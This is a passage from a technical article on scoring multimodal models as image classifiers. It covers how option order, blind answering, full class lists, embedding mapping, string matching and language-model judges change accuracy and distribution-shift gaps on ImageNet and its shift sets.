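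### The order of the options

Models sometimes favour an option because of its position, but in recent multimodal models the effect is often small. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, found that shuffling the options changed accuracy by 0.33 points and left the ranking of the models unchanged. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested shuffling on six-option questions about videos. On deliberately misleading questions, the accuracy of five of eight open models changed by at most two points, but Qwen3-Omni's fell by 11.2 points.

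Position bias that is small on an easy test may be larger on a harder one. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba in which four language models answered text questions with the options in every possible order. Position bias was detectable only when a model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the model made too few errors for the bias to show. Most ImageNet scores with four random options are above 95%, but scores with hard distractors or on a shift set can easily fall within Tamba's range.

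Suppose a model is unsure about 5% of the photographs and 40% of the sketches. It picks the first option whenever it is unsure and answers correctly otherwise. If the right answer always comes first, the model scores 100% on both sets. If the right answer is equally likely to be in any of four positions, it scores an average of 96.25% on the photographs and 70% on the sketches. Random placement therefore gives the model the same expected score as if it had guessed at random when unsure, and the chance correction can account for that.

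### Answering without the picture

Models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the text alone. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the image. In a converted benchmark, a question such as "What is the main object in this image?" contains no clue to the answer, so any clue has to come from the options.

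Random distractors contain no such clue if every class has equally many pictures. With $K$ classes and $k$ options, the probability that $c$ is the label and a particular set of $k-1$ other names are the distractors is

$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1}{\binom{K-1}{k-1}}$$

whichever class $c$ is. Each of the four names in a question is therefore equally likely to be the answer, and no strategy can beat 25% without looking at the picture.

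Hard distractors break this symmetry. If "lens cap" always comes with "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", while "shower cap" has a different set of neighbours, this group of four appears only when the answer is "lens cap". A model that had learned the groups could answer without the picture. Even a model that had not learned them might guess that the answer is the name most closely related to the other three.

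*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* proposes catching this by training a text-only model on some of a benchmark's questions and answers and measuring its accuracy on the rest. On VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, whose questions come from templates, training raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy by 17.9 and 13.1 points. Converted label benchmarks also use templates, and one with fixed distractors for each class could well show a larger gain.

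Accuracy without the picture needs the chance correction too. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) measures how much of a model's accuracy survives without the picture with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the picture and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. For a small multimodal model, the uncorrected ratio was almost the same on two benchmarks, 0.83 on BLINK and 0.85 on MathVerse. After the correction it was 0.27 and 0.66, so the model relied on the pictures far more on BLINK.

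Deleting the questions that models answer correctly without the image can bias scores. Testers can avoid this by keeping all the questions and reporting the blind score beside the ordinary one. *MIRAGE* (2026) proposes removing every question that at least one of the tested models gets right blind. With four options, this also removes many questions whose text gives no clue to the answer, because if five models guess independently, at least one of them is right by luck on 76% of the questions. Every model's blind guess is wrong on the questions that remain, so a model that repeats that guess when it can't recognise a sketch would score 0% on those sketches instead of 25%.

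## The full list of class names in the prompt

When the prompt lists every class name in the dataset, the tester does not have to choose distractors. On ImageNet, the model picks one name out of 1,000, as an ordinary classifier does. But models are less reliable at replying with one of 1,000 names than with one of four letters, so the tester needs a rule for replies that are not on the list.

Kisel and colleagues gave four models such a prompt and asked for the single name that best describes the main object in each of their 31,250 relabelled photographs. These are ordinary ImageNet photographs, not a shift set. The fifth model in their study, PaliGemma 2, could not accept a prompt that long.

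### Answers outside the list

The table shows how often the four models gave an out-of-list answer, in percent. The last column, calculated from Kisel and colleagues' counts, is the share of these answers that embedding mapping turned into a correct label.

| Model | All photographs | Photographs with only the original label | Photographs with no ImageNet object | Mapped to a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
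| InternVL3.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 3.4 | 16.4 | 23 |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5 | 8.7 | 24.2 | 32 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8 | 23.6 | 42.5 | 40 |

The last column leaves out photographs in which the annotators found no ImageNet object. Kisel and colleagues accept any answer for those, so their figure for Qwen3-VL is higher, at 38.75%.

A high rate of out-of-list answers does not necessarily mean that a model recognises less. InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL gave almost the same number of correct names from the list, although Qwen3-VL answered outside it about twelve times as often. All four models gave out-of-list answers most often when no name on the list fitted the picture. In one photograph, GPT-4o called a bird a seagull. ImageNet has no gull class, and the annotators had settled for "albatross" (plus "mountain"), so GPT-4o's answer was arguably the better description.

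Kisel and colleagues also sorted the out-of-list answers by kind. About 35% of GPT-4o's were fragments of a listed name (as "bridge" would be for "suspension bridge"), and 6% were refusals such as "I don't know". Another 3% exactly matched a name from a different list, the widely used ImageNet names that OpenAI published. GPT-4o may have memorized these names in training, or they may be common words for the objects. The remaining 55% fit none of these categories.

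### Mapping a reply to the nearest name

Strict matching counts every out-of-list answer as wrong, whereas embedding mapping replaces it with the nearest class name. Embedding mapping compares vectors the way CLIP does when it matches an image with a name, but it gets both vectors from a text encoder and does not use the image.

Qwen3-VL called a photograph labelled "suspension bridge" a "Brooklyn bridge". No ImageNet class has that name, so strict matching marks the reply wrong. For the mapping, the encoder turns "Brooklyn bridge" into a vector and compares it with the vectors of all 1,000 class names. If the highest cosines were 0.81 for "suspension bridge", 0.74 for "steel arch bridge" and 0.66 for "viaduct", the mapping would return "suspension bridge" and the reply would count as correct. These values are invented, since Kisel and colleagues do not report the outcome for this photograph.

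The same procedure can count a mistake as correct. Qwen3-VL called a photographed lens cap a "camera lens", which is a different object, but the reply is scored as correct if "lens cap" is the nearest class name. The mapping also assigns "I don't know" to some class, because one of the names is always nearest.

The choice of encoder matters a good deal for open questions, where the mapping has to process every reply. Kisel and colleagues compared three encoders, each with and without templates such as "a photo of a ...". Qwen3-VL's accuracy on open questions ranged from 57.65% to 68.74%, and GPT-4o's from 63.91% to 70.92%. Templates helped with all three encoders. They then used the best encoder for each model, chosen on the same photographs, so their mapped scores are probably a little too high. The choice of encoder matters less with a full-list prompt, because the mapping processes only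 the out-of-list answers.

Scoring every listed name, as Zhang and colleagues did, would make the mapping unnecessary. But Kisel and colleagues estimate that with 1,000 classes, this takes 1,000 times as much computation as letting the model write its reply.

### Three scores for the same model

The next table gives accuracy on the original ImageNet labels, in percent.

| Model | Full list, strict matching | Full list, with mapping | Open question, with mapping |
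|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.40 | 76.40 | 70.92 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.14 | 64.31 | 59.23 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.86 | 66.74 | 68.74 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.40 | 52.66 | 62.00 |

GPT-4o leads LLaVA-OneVision by 32 points under strict matching, 24 with the mapping and only 9 on the open question. InternVL3.5 is slightly ahead of Qwen3-VL in the first column and 9.5 points behind it in the last. Readers would get a rather different view of the models depending on which column a paper reported.

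Mapping adds 9.3 points to LLaVA-OneVision's score, but out-of-list answers can't explain all of its gap with GPT-4o. Even if every one of them had been correct, the model would have scored only about 70%, still below GPT-4o.

Removing the list from the prompt raises LLaVA-OneVision's score by another 9.3 points and Qwen3-VL's by 2.0, whereas GPT-4o and InternVL3.5 do about five points better with the list, as expected. Both columns use the same mapping, so the difference must come from the prompts. A likely reason is that LLaVA-OneVision handles very long prompts poorly. It evidently knows most of the names, because it picks the right one from four random options 99% of the time. If so, its full-list score depends on how well it searches a long text as well as how well it recognises objects.

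### Several pictures in one request

The list also makes the test expensive, because the tester has to send it with every request. Suppose the list takes 10,000 tokens and a million input tokens cost $2.50, which was GPT-4o's price in 2025. Sending the list with each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs would cost $1,250. With 100 photographs per request, it would cost $12.50.

Kisel and colleagues measured how such grouping affects accuracy on a sample of 625 photographs, one per class. They also tried numbering the names in the list and having the model reply with a number. All figures are percent accuracy under strict matching.

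| Model | One picture per request | Ten pictures per request | Class numbers instead of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.92 | 74.24 | 70.24 |
| Qwen3-VL | 64.96 | 64.16 | 48.00 |
| InternVL3.5 | 63.68 | not tested | 57.60 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.56 | 27.20 | 7.68 |

GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL did about equally well with one picture per request and with ten, but LLaVA-OneVision lost more than a third of its correct answers with ten. Kisel and colleagues therefore used ten pictures per request for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL in the main test, and one for LLaVA-OneVision. InternVL3.5 accepted only one picture per request.

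On the 625 photographs, Qwen3-VL gave 28 out-of-list answers with one picture per request and 61 with ten, although its accuracy hardly changed. The number of pictures per request may therefore explain part of the difference between its out-of-list rate of 10.5% and InternVL3.5's rate of 0.9%.

Asking for class numbers almost eliminated out-of-list answers but lowered scores sharply. Qwen3-VL fell from 64.16% to 48.00%, and LLaVA-OneVision from 42.56% to 7.68%. The model has to recognise the object, find its name in the list and copy the number beside it. If it copies the wrong number, no mapping can recover what it recognised, because that number is unrelated to the object. This format looks most like the original task, since an ordinary classifier also outputs a class number, but it was the worst of the tested formats for all four models.

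The order of the pictures also matters. Kisel and colleagues sent 6,250 photographs, ten from each class, in requests of ten. In one run they mixed the classes at random, and in the other each request contained a single class.

| Model | Labels used for scoring | Mixed classes | One class per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | original | 75.78 | 86.03 |
| GPT-4o | new | 80.82 | 84.61 |
| Qwen3-VL | original | 63.47 | 76.96 |
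| Qwen3-VL | new | 70.83 | 78.19 |

Grouping raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 points on the same photographs. Kisel and colleagues found that the models often gave every picture in a group the same label. If that label is right, the model is also marked correct on the hard pictures in the group, including those in which the annotators could not find the labelled object. This would explain why GPT-4o gained much more on the original labels than on the new ones.

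A tester can easily create such groups by accident, since image datasets often keep each class in its own folder. If the tester shuffles the reference set but reads the shift set folder by folder, such grouping could hide a 10-point gap.

Repeating the test made little difference by comparison. GPT-4o's answers vary slightly even at its least random setting, but its mean accuracy over 31 runs on the 625 photographs was 74.69%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.19 points.

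### Shapes hidden in scenes

Researchers have also used full-list prompts with much stranger images. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on images that start blurred and low in colour and contrast, roughly as a newborn sees, and become clearer during training. For comparison, they prompted GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-4-Scout with all 1,000 ImageNet class names.

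The pictures came from IllusionBench-IN, a set of 6,874 images in which the parts of a scene, such as a forest or a market, form the outline of one of 16 objects, such as a teapot. Each request contained one picture, and each model had one attempt. The prompt included instructions to guess when uncertain and never mention the uncertainty, which should discourage replies like "I don't know".

To score the replies, Lu and colleagues sorted ImageNet's classes into 16 groups for the shapes and 11 for the scenes. Shape recall is the percentage of pictures for which the chosen class belongs to the hidden object's group.

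| Model | Shape recall |
|---|---|
| Best classifier trained by Lu and colleagues | 36.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.24 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder | 16.72 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.45 |
| GPT-4o | 15.17 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.47 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 8.71 |

Lu and colleagues write that the multimodal models did poorly despite explicit instructions to spot the shape. But the prompt they quote is only an instruction to classify the image. An image of a forest in the form of a teapot shows both, and the prompt gives no reason to prefer the teapot as the answer. Most of the models outside their own family named the scene about 60% of the time. The low scores could therefore mean that GPT-4o failed to see the teapot, or that it saw both and named the forest. Asking directly which object the scene forms would help distinguish these explanations.

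The list also lacks names for some of the hidden objects. ImageNet has no "dolphin" class, for example, so a model that recognises the dolphin has to choose a related name such as "killer whale" to be marked correct. Lu and colleagues give no matching scores for ordinary photographs of the 16 objects, so the gap in accuracy between ordinary and hidden-object images can't be calculated.

### Full-list results on three shift sets

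Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, do provide scores for a reference set and several shift sets. They are best known for splitting visual tasks into chains of simple prompts. To locate a sheep, for instance, they ask which cells of a grid contain part of it, then repeat this on the remaining cells. For classification, they give the model all the class names in a single prompt, together with a batch of pictures, normally 100. An early version of the paper, submitted to ICLR 2025, already describes this full-list format, so their use of it predates the tests by Lu and colleagues and by Kisel and colleagues.

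The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent and the three gaps in percentage points, calculated from their results. OpenCLIP H is a large contrastive classifier.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 gap | ImageNet-Sketch gap | ImageNet-R gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 5.6 | 9.9 | −7.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8 | −1.0 | 5.4 | −7.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9 | 4.1 | 16.7 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9 | 8.4 | 5.4 | −7.5 |
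| o4-mini | 55.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5 | 6.2 | 4.4 | −10.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 49.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −15.9 |
| OpenCLIP H | 84.4 | 6.0 | 11.1 | −9.4 |

For most of these models, the ImageNetV2 gap is again four to nine points. With 26 random options, Liu and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.6 points for a smaller version of Qwen2-VL. This fits the argument that most near misses don't count as errors when the list is short, which hides much of the gap. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.2 are exceptions, and it is not clear why.

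Six of the seven multimodal models scored higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, Llama 3.2 by almost 16 points. These scores are weak evidence for Ramachandran and colleagues' conclusion that the models are resilient to this kind of shift because, as in Geigle and colleagues' results, the two scores cover different sets of classes, and ImageNet-R's 200 are easier to tell apart. The models might score lower on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet if both scores covered the same 200 classes.

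ImageNet-Sketch allows a fairer comparison because it has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. All seven models were less accurate on the sketches than on ImageNet's photographs, with gaps ranging from 2.0 points for Llama 3.2 to 16.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 3.2's small gap doesn't mean it is the most robust, since it got fewer than half of the photographs right. If the list of class names causes a model to answer wrongly on some share $h$ of the pictures, whatever they show, both of its accuracies are multiplied by $1-h$, and so is the gap. With $h = 0.3$, a model that could recognise 80% of the photographs and 65% of the sketches would score 56% and 45.5%, so its gap would fall from 15 points to 10.5 only because it handles the list badly.

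Ramachandran and colleagues also tested the models on two collections of ImageNet photographs copied with added noise, blur and similar damage. Both collections have the same classes as the reference set. On one of them, GPT-4o lost 14.7 points, OpenCLIP H lost 17.4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 22.1.

### What the controls cover

For tasks that need a chain of prompts, Ramachandran and colleagues ran three controls. They applied the multimodal models' restrictions to specialised vision models, calculated the score of a model that answers every step correctly, and showed the multimodal models a blank image to measure blind guessing. They ran none of these controls for classification, where they chose the best of several prompts for each model on a small validation set and varied the number of pictures per request on 500 ImageNet photographs.

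In the second check, o4-mini became much less accurate as the number of pictures grew, so its 55.9% on ImageNet partly reflects the effect of classifying 100 pictures at once. Two other reasoning models, o1 and o3, did better with larger batches. On subsets of 1,000 pictures, o3 scored 78.0% on ImageNet and 69.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, a gap of 8.9 points, compared with 10.6 for GPT-4o. With so few pictures, sampling error alone could easily explain the difference between the two gaps.

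Their description of the classification test does not mention shuffling the pictures. If each request of 100 pictures contained only a few classes, copied labels could have raised the scores, as in the grouped test by Kisel and colleagues. The effect might also differ between datasets, because ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class and ImageNetV2 has 10.

Nor do they specify how they scored out-of-list answers, which can change a gap in either direction. If a share $r$ of the replies is off the list and the mapping finds the correct label for a share $m$ of those, strict matching lowers accuracy by $r \times m$. The two matching rules therefore produce gaps that differ by

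$$\text{gap}_{\text{strict}} - \text{gap}_{\text{mapped}} = r_{\text{shift}}\, m_{\text{shift}} - r_{\text{ref}}\, m_{\text{ref}}$$

Strict matching could widen or narrow the gap. Models give answers outside the list more often on difficult pictures, which would widen it, but the mapping also succeeds less often on those pictures, which would narrow it. Kisel and colleagues' photographs, scored against their new labels, give an idea of the size of the two effects. The mapping added 10.4 points to LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on photographs where the annotators saw only the object in the original label, and 6.2 points where they had replaced the label with a single different one. For GPT-4o the gains were 0.7 and 1.2 points. If photographs and sketches differed in the same way, strict matching would narrow LLaVA-OneVision's gap by about four points and widen GPT-4o's by half a point.

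### Why 200 names are more lenient than 1,000

Studies usually offer only the dataset's own classes, so the number of candidate names for embedding mapping also differs on ImageNet-R. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), for instance, evaluates CLIP on 200 classes for ImageNet-R but 1,000 for ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch. If a tester does the same with a multimodal language model, an answer can be mapped to any of 199 wrong names on ImageNet-R, compared with 999 on the other two datasets.

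Suppose a model replies "tower" to a drawing of a lighthouse. Among 1,000 names, "water tower" may be the nearest to the reply, which then counts as wrong. If a shorter list includes "lighthouse" but not "water tower", "lighthouse" may be the nearest, and the same reply counts as right. Removing wrong names never makes the mapping miss a correct label that it would have found with the full list.

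The shorter list can also cause a wrong answer to be scored as correct. If the model answers "water tower" for an image of a lighthouse, the answer is marked wrong under the list of 1,000 names, which includes "water tower". The list of 200 omits that name, so the mapping may convert the answer to "lighthouse". Strict matching would mark it wrong with either list.

We can roughly estimate the size of the effect by treating the 200 names as a random selection from the 1,000 that includes the correct one. If the correct name is the $r$-th nearest to the reply among all 1,000, the formula for 199 random distractors gives a probability of about $0.8^{\,r-1}$ that it is the nearest of the 200. That is 80% for the second-nearest name, 64% for the third and 41% for the fifth. If 10% of a model's replies were off the list and the correct name was always third nearest, the mapping would add 6.4 points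 with 200 names and nothing with 1,000. The real probabilities may well be higher, because ImageNet-R's classes are less alike than a random selection would be.

To remove this difference, a tester can use the same names for both sets. The tester can offer only the 200 ImageNet-R names, both for the drawings and for ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. Alternatively, the tester can keep all 1,000 names in the prompt and the mapping for both sets, but still limit the reference photographs to the 200 classes. The second version is harder because a model can still mislabel a lighthouse as a water tower, but it is equally strict for both sets.

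## Open answers and the rules that score them

An open question offers the model no class names, so the matching rule decides the score of every reply.

In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (2025), Conti, Mancini and colleagues asked 13 multimodal models "What type of object is in this image?" and scored the replies by four measures. The models are all public, have up to about 8 billion parameters, and include LLaVA-1.5, InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL. The ten datasets contain about 84,000 images of everyday objects, places, textures, human actions, land seen from satellites, flowers, dishes, pets, cars and aircraft. None of the datasets is a shift set or a reference set for another, so the results contain no robustness gaps, but they do show how much a score can depend on the matching rule.

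### The four measures

String inclusion is the rule that Zhang and colleagues used on ordinary ImageNet. With $y$ for the label and $\hat{y}$ for the reply,

$$\text{inclusion}(y,\hat{y}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} \text{ contains } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule rejects "sofa" when the label is "couch", and "labrador" when the label is "labrador dog". It accepts "trash can" when the label is "can".

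The second measure uses Llama 3.2 3B, a small text model, as a judge. The model receives the label and the reply and gives a score of 1 if it judges that they agree and 0 if not. The score depends on the model and its instructions rather than on a formula.

The other two measures compare vectors. Semantic similarity turns the whole reply and the label into vectors with a text encoder $g$ (here Sentence-BERT) and takes their cosine:

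$$\text{semantic}(y,\hat{y}) = \cos\big(g(\hat{y}),\, g(y)\big)$$

A long sentence can score low even if it names the object. Concept similarity therefore splits the reply into phrases and keeps only the best one:

$$\text{concept}(y,\hat{y}) = \max_{p \,\in\, \text{split}(\hat{y})} \text{semantic}(y,p)$$

For a one-word reply, the two similarities are equal. Neither is an accuracy, since an average of 0.6 does not mean 60% of the replies were right. To get an accuracy, a tester has to set a threshold or map each reply to the nearest class name, as Kisel and colleagues did.

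### Three replies to a goldfinch

Suppose the label is "goldfinch" and three models give the replies below. The similarities are invented, but the other entries follow from the definitions.

| Reply | String inclusion | Semantic similarity | Concept similarity | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American goldfinch on a feeder | 1 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1 |
| small yellow bird | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | depends on its instructions |
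| a canary, not a goldfinch | 1 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0 |

String inclusion gives full marks to the reply that denies the label. Concept similarity makes the same mistake, because splitting the reply isolates "a goldfinch" and drops the "not". Semantic similarity uses the whole sentence, but a sentence about canaries and goldfinches is still close in topic to "goldfinch". With these values, any threshold low enough to accept the reply about the bird on the feeder also accepts the reply about the canary.

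A language model acting as the judge can take account of the "not", but it may fail to. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) examined cases in which people disagreed with a judge's scores for replies to picture questions. Most of the disagreements came from superficial keyword matching or excessive leniency, and either could lead a judge to accept the canary.

"Small yellow bird" is true but too broad, and testers give their judges different instructions for scoring such replies. The judge in *Bridging Coarse and Fine Recognition* (2026) gives 1 for a synonym, 0.8 for a broader or narrower term, and 0 otherwise. This reply would probably earn 0.8. In *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (2025), the judge receives the full class list and accepts a reply only if the reply rules out every other class. Under that rule, "small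 yellow bird" would pass if the other classes were "ostrich" and "penguin" but fail if one of them was "canary".

### Rankings under the four measures

The table gives averages over the ten datasets, with similarities multiplied by 100. The numbers in brackets are ranks among the 13 multimodal models, and tied models share the better rank. The last three rows are contrastive methods.

| Model | String inclusion | Judge | Semantic similarity | Concept similarity |
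|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 24.6 (1) | 56.7 (2) | 40.0 (1) | 59.2 (1) |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 22.9 (2) | 60.3 (1) | 38.3 (5) | 57.7 (4) |
| InternVL2 8B | 18.6 (4) | 49.3 (6) | 36.8 (7) | 57.8 (3) |
| Phi-3-Vision | 12.7 (8) | 44.4 (13) | 32.7 (13) | 46.2 (11) |
| InstructBLIP | 10.9 (11) | 46.2 (12) | 39.1 (2) | 46.4 (10) |
| Idefics2 | 8.2 (13) | 47.3 (9) | 38.8 (3) | 44.3 (13) |
| CaSED, no list | 14.9 | 38.2 | 50.2 | 50.9 |
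| CLIP retrieval, no list | 19.1 | 33.2 | 37.3 | 56.0 |
| CLIP with a list | 67.9 | 67.9 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

Idefics2 ranks last by string inclusion but joint third by semantic similarity, probably because its replies are short. Picking out the best phrase raises its similarity by only 5.5 points, compared with 21 points for InternVL2 8B, whose replies evidently contain many more words unrelated to the label.

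CLIP's results show how strongly semantic similarity depends on wording. Given a list of class names, CLIP was right 67.9% of the time and averaged 82.0 on semantic similarity. Since a right name scores 100, its wrong names must have averaged about 44. That is higher than the average for any multimodal model, which was at most 40.0 even with right replies included.

String inclusion and the judge disagree most on the car dataset. Its labels give the make, model and year of production, and string inclusion requires the whole label, so no model scored above 0.1%. The judge's scores ranged from 30.0% to 84.4%. LLaVA-OneVision 7B scored highest, beating CLIP with a list (76.2%), although it had the lowest concept similarity of the 13 models on that dataset. The judge was probably accepting replies such as "car". String inclusion is almost certainly too strict here and the judge too lenient.

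A change of prompt can raise one measure and lower another. When Conti and colleagues asked the models to describe the picture, string inclusion on the pet dataset rose for 12 of the 13 models, while the judge's score fell for all 13. For InternVL2 4B, string inclusion rose by 16.3 points and the judge's score fell by 20.4. A longer reply is more likely to contain the breed's name somewhere, but it also contains more text that the judge could mark wrong.

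A model's rank can also depend on how the tester uses the judge. In another experiment, Llama 3.2 picked the better of two replies at a time. Phi-3-Vision ranked third of the 13 models in these comparisons but last on the yes-or-no verdicts.

A reply that names an unlabelled object in the picture also scores lower on all four measures. To estimate how often this happens, Conti and colleagues ran RAM++, a model that lists what it finds in a picture. For each model tested, between 30% and 60% of the wrong replies closely matched something on that list. Some of these matches may be broader names for the labelled object, since RAM++ could well tag a pug as "dog".

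Researchers still use string inclusion. *Fine-R1* (2026) reports it for six datasets of similar-looking classes, which it divides into classes used to train its own model and classes held back. On flowers, seven general-purpose models scored between 25% and 54% on the first group and at most about 2% on the second. String inclusion can't show whether the models failed to recognise the flowers in the second group or knew them by other names.

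### Contrastive methods with and without a list

Conti and colleagues compared the multimodal models with two contrastive methods that also work without a list. CLIP retrieval answers with the caption from a large database that best fits the picture. CaSED extracts candidate names from such captions and chooses among them. Conti and colleagues conclude that the multimodal models generally do better. Across four groups of datasets and four measures, they counted 11 of 16 combinations in which a multimodal model came first, though their table seems to show 12.

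This finding depends on the measure. According to the judge, all 13 models beat both methods. By semantic similarity, none of them beats CaSED, whose short answers suit that measure. CLIP retrieval has a higher average string inclusion than ten of the 13. The count of 11 also comes from comparing the best of 13 models with the better of two methods, which favours the multimodal models.

CLIP with a list scores well above every multimodal model on all four averages. Qwen2-VL 7B, the best of these models, scores 60.3% under the judge and 22.9% under string inclusion, compared with CLIP's 67.9%. On the everyday objects and places, however, it scores 78.7% under the judge, slightly more than CLIP's 76.4%.

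Conti and colleagues found the same kind of split when they tested commercial models on some of the datasets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77.3% with the judge and 39.0% with string inclusion, while CLIP, given a list of names to choose from, scored 75.5%. Whether Claude trails CLIP therefore depends on the matching rule. The rule hardly affects CLIP's score, because CLIP can only answer with names from the list.

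### What matching errors do to a gap

A matching rule can reject right replies and accept wrong ones. Let $a$ be the true accuracy, $m$ the share of right replies that the rule rejects, and $f$ the share of wrong replies that it accepts. The measured accuracy is then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

If $m$ and $f$ are the same on the reference set and the shift set, the rule only shrinks the gap:

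$$\text{measured gap} = (1-m-f) \times \text{true gap}$$

With $m$ at 5% and $f$ at zero on both sets, a true gap of 5 points would read as 4.75.

Unequal errors do more damage. In the following invented example, a model answers 90% of the reference pictures and 85% of the shifted ones correctly. The rule accepts no wrong replies, but it rejects 5% of the right replies on the reference set and 15% on the shift set:

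$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.85 \times 0.85 = 72.25\%$$

The measured gap is now 13.25 points instead of 5. The rejection rate for replies is ten percentage points higher on the shift set, and this difference accounts for 8.5 of the 13.25 points, which is more than the true gap.

The value of $m$ is likely to rise with the shift. In a photograph of a goldfish, the goldfish is the obvious answer, but ImageNet-R also contains tattoos, and a model shown a goldfish tattooed on an arm may reply "a tattoo". That correctly answers "What type of object is in this image?", but string inclusion rejects it, a judge given only the answer and the label will probably reject it too, and its vector is unlikely to be close to that of "goldfish". The same could happen with "origami", "a toy" or "a pencil drawing". Semantic similarity will also usually score "a black-and-white drawing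 of a goldfish" lower than "a goldfish", although both name the fish.

If a model answers "a tattoo" when shown a tattoo of a goldfish, the tester can't tell whether it recognised the goldfish. The tester can ask what the tattoo shows, or word the original question to allow for renditions, for example "What does this picture or object depict?" The tester would have to use the new wording for the photographs as well.

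The effect can also go the other way. If unusual pictures prompt longer descriptions, string inclusion may miss fewer right replies on the shift set, as it apparently did for the pets. A rule that accepts some wrong replies also adds more to the score on the shift set, where there are more wrong replies. With $m$ at zero and $f$ at 20% on both sets, the accuracies of 90% and 85% would become 92% and 88%, and the gap would shrink from 5 points to 4.

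### Agreement between judges and people

To estimate $m$ and $f$, a tester has to compare the rule's verdicts with people's. Raw agreement can be misleading, because two graders who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time. Studies therefore often report Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi, which rescale agreement the way chance-corrected accuracy rescales scores, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two measures calculate chance agreement slightly differently.

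The most detailed case for language-model judges comes from research on text questions. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks that people often call judging. In one, the judge receives a question and a reply and decides whether the reply is right. In the other, which the paper calls answer matching, the judge also receives the correct answer and only has to decide whether the reply means the same thing.

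On hard mathematics problems, where a program could check the replies, DeepSeek v3's grades agreed with the program's verdicts at a Scott's pi of 0.72 without the correct answer and 0.98 with it. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 with the correct answer. Multiple-choice results for the same problems agreed poorly with the program's verdicts on open replies (0.26), mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve unaided.

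Two of the researchers in Chandak and colleagues' study graded replies by hand for questions with answers in ordinary language. When recent large models judged whether replies matched the reference answers, they agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. The researchers note that older models were much worse at this, so a result for one model is weak evidence of how well another will judge.

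A label conversion is a form of answer matching, because the judge receives the label. But Chandak and colleagues compared graders only on questions that both annotators considered specific enough and that had one right answer, which left 493 of 800 questions from one benchmark and 126 of 198 from the other. "What type of object is in this image?" often fails both conditions, because a photograph may show several objects and the question doesn't specify whether "bird" is precise enough. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test responses that list several answers to raise the chance of a match, such as "a goldfinch or a canary".

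Several newer studies checked judges on questions about pictures. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) reports the highest agreement. One of its researchers graded replies without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with the judge on 342 of 348 (kappa = 0.966). The judge was stricter than the researcher in three of the six disagreements and more lenient in the other three.

*VISTAQA* (2026) compared three matching rules with human verdicts on 250 replies. GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of 0.864, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.840. Exact matching had an accuracy of 52%, but its kappa and F1 score were both zero. An F1 score of zero means it accepted no correct replies, and the 52% is the share of replies in the sample that were wrong.

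Judges agree with humans less often when the labels are open to interpretation. *Pothen* (2026) tests whether models can tell where cultural objects come from. Its judge agreed with the final human labels 88% of the time (kappa 0.759). The human annotators had agreed with one another about as often before they settled their differences (88%, kappa 0.767), so a better judge might not match the final labels much more often.

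*Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* tests a judge model on open answers to classification questions, which makes it the closest test to a converted label benchmark. The judge matched one annotator on 136 to 142 of 150 replies (91% to 95%), depending on the version of its instructions. Gemma-4-31B both wrote and judged all the replies, so the agreement may differ for replies from other models.

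Another way to check a judge is to score the same replies with a different one. *MInfoVisQA* (2026) did this with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, and the ranking of the four models that wrote the replies stayed the same. This supports the ranking, but if all three judges reject "a tattoo", they will all exaggerate the gap.

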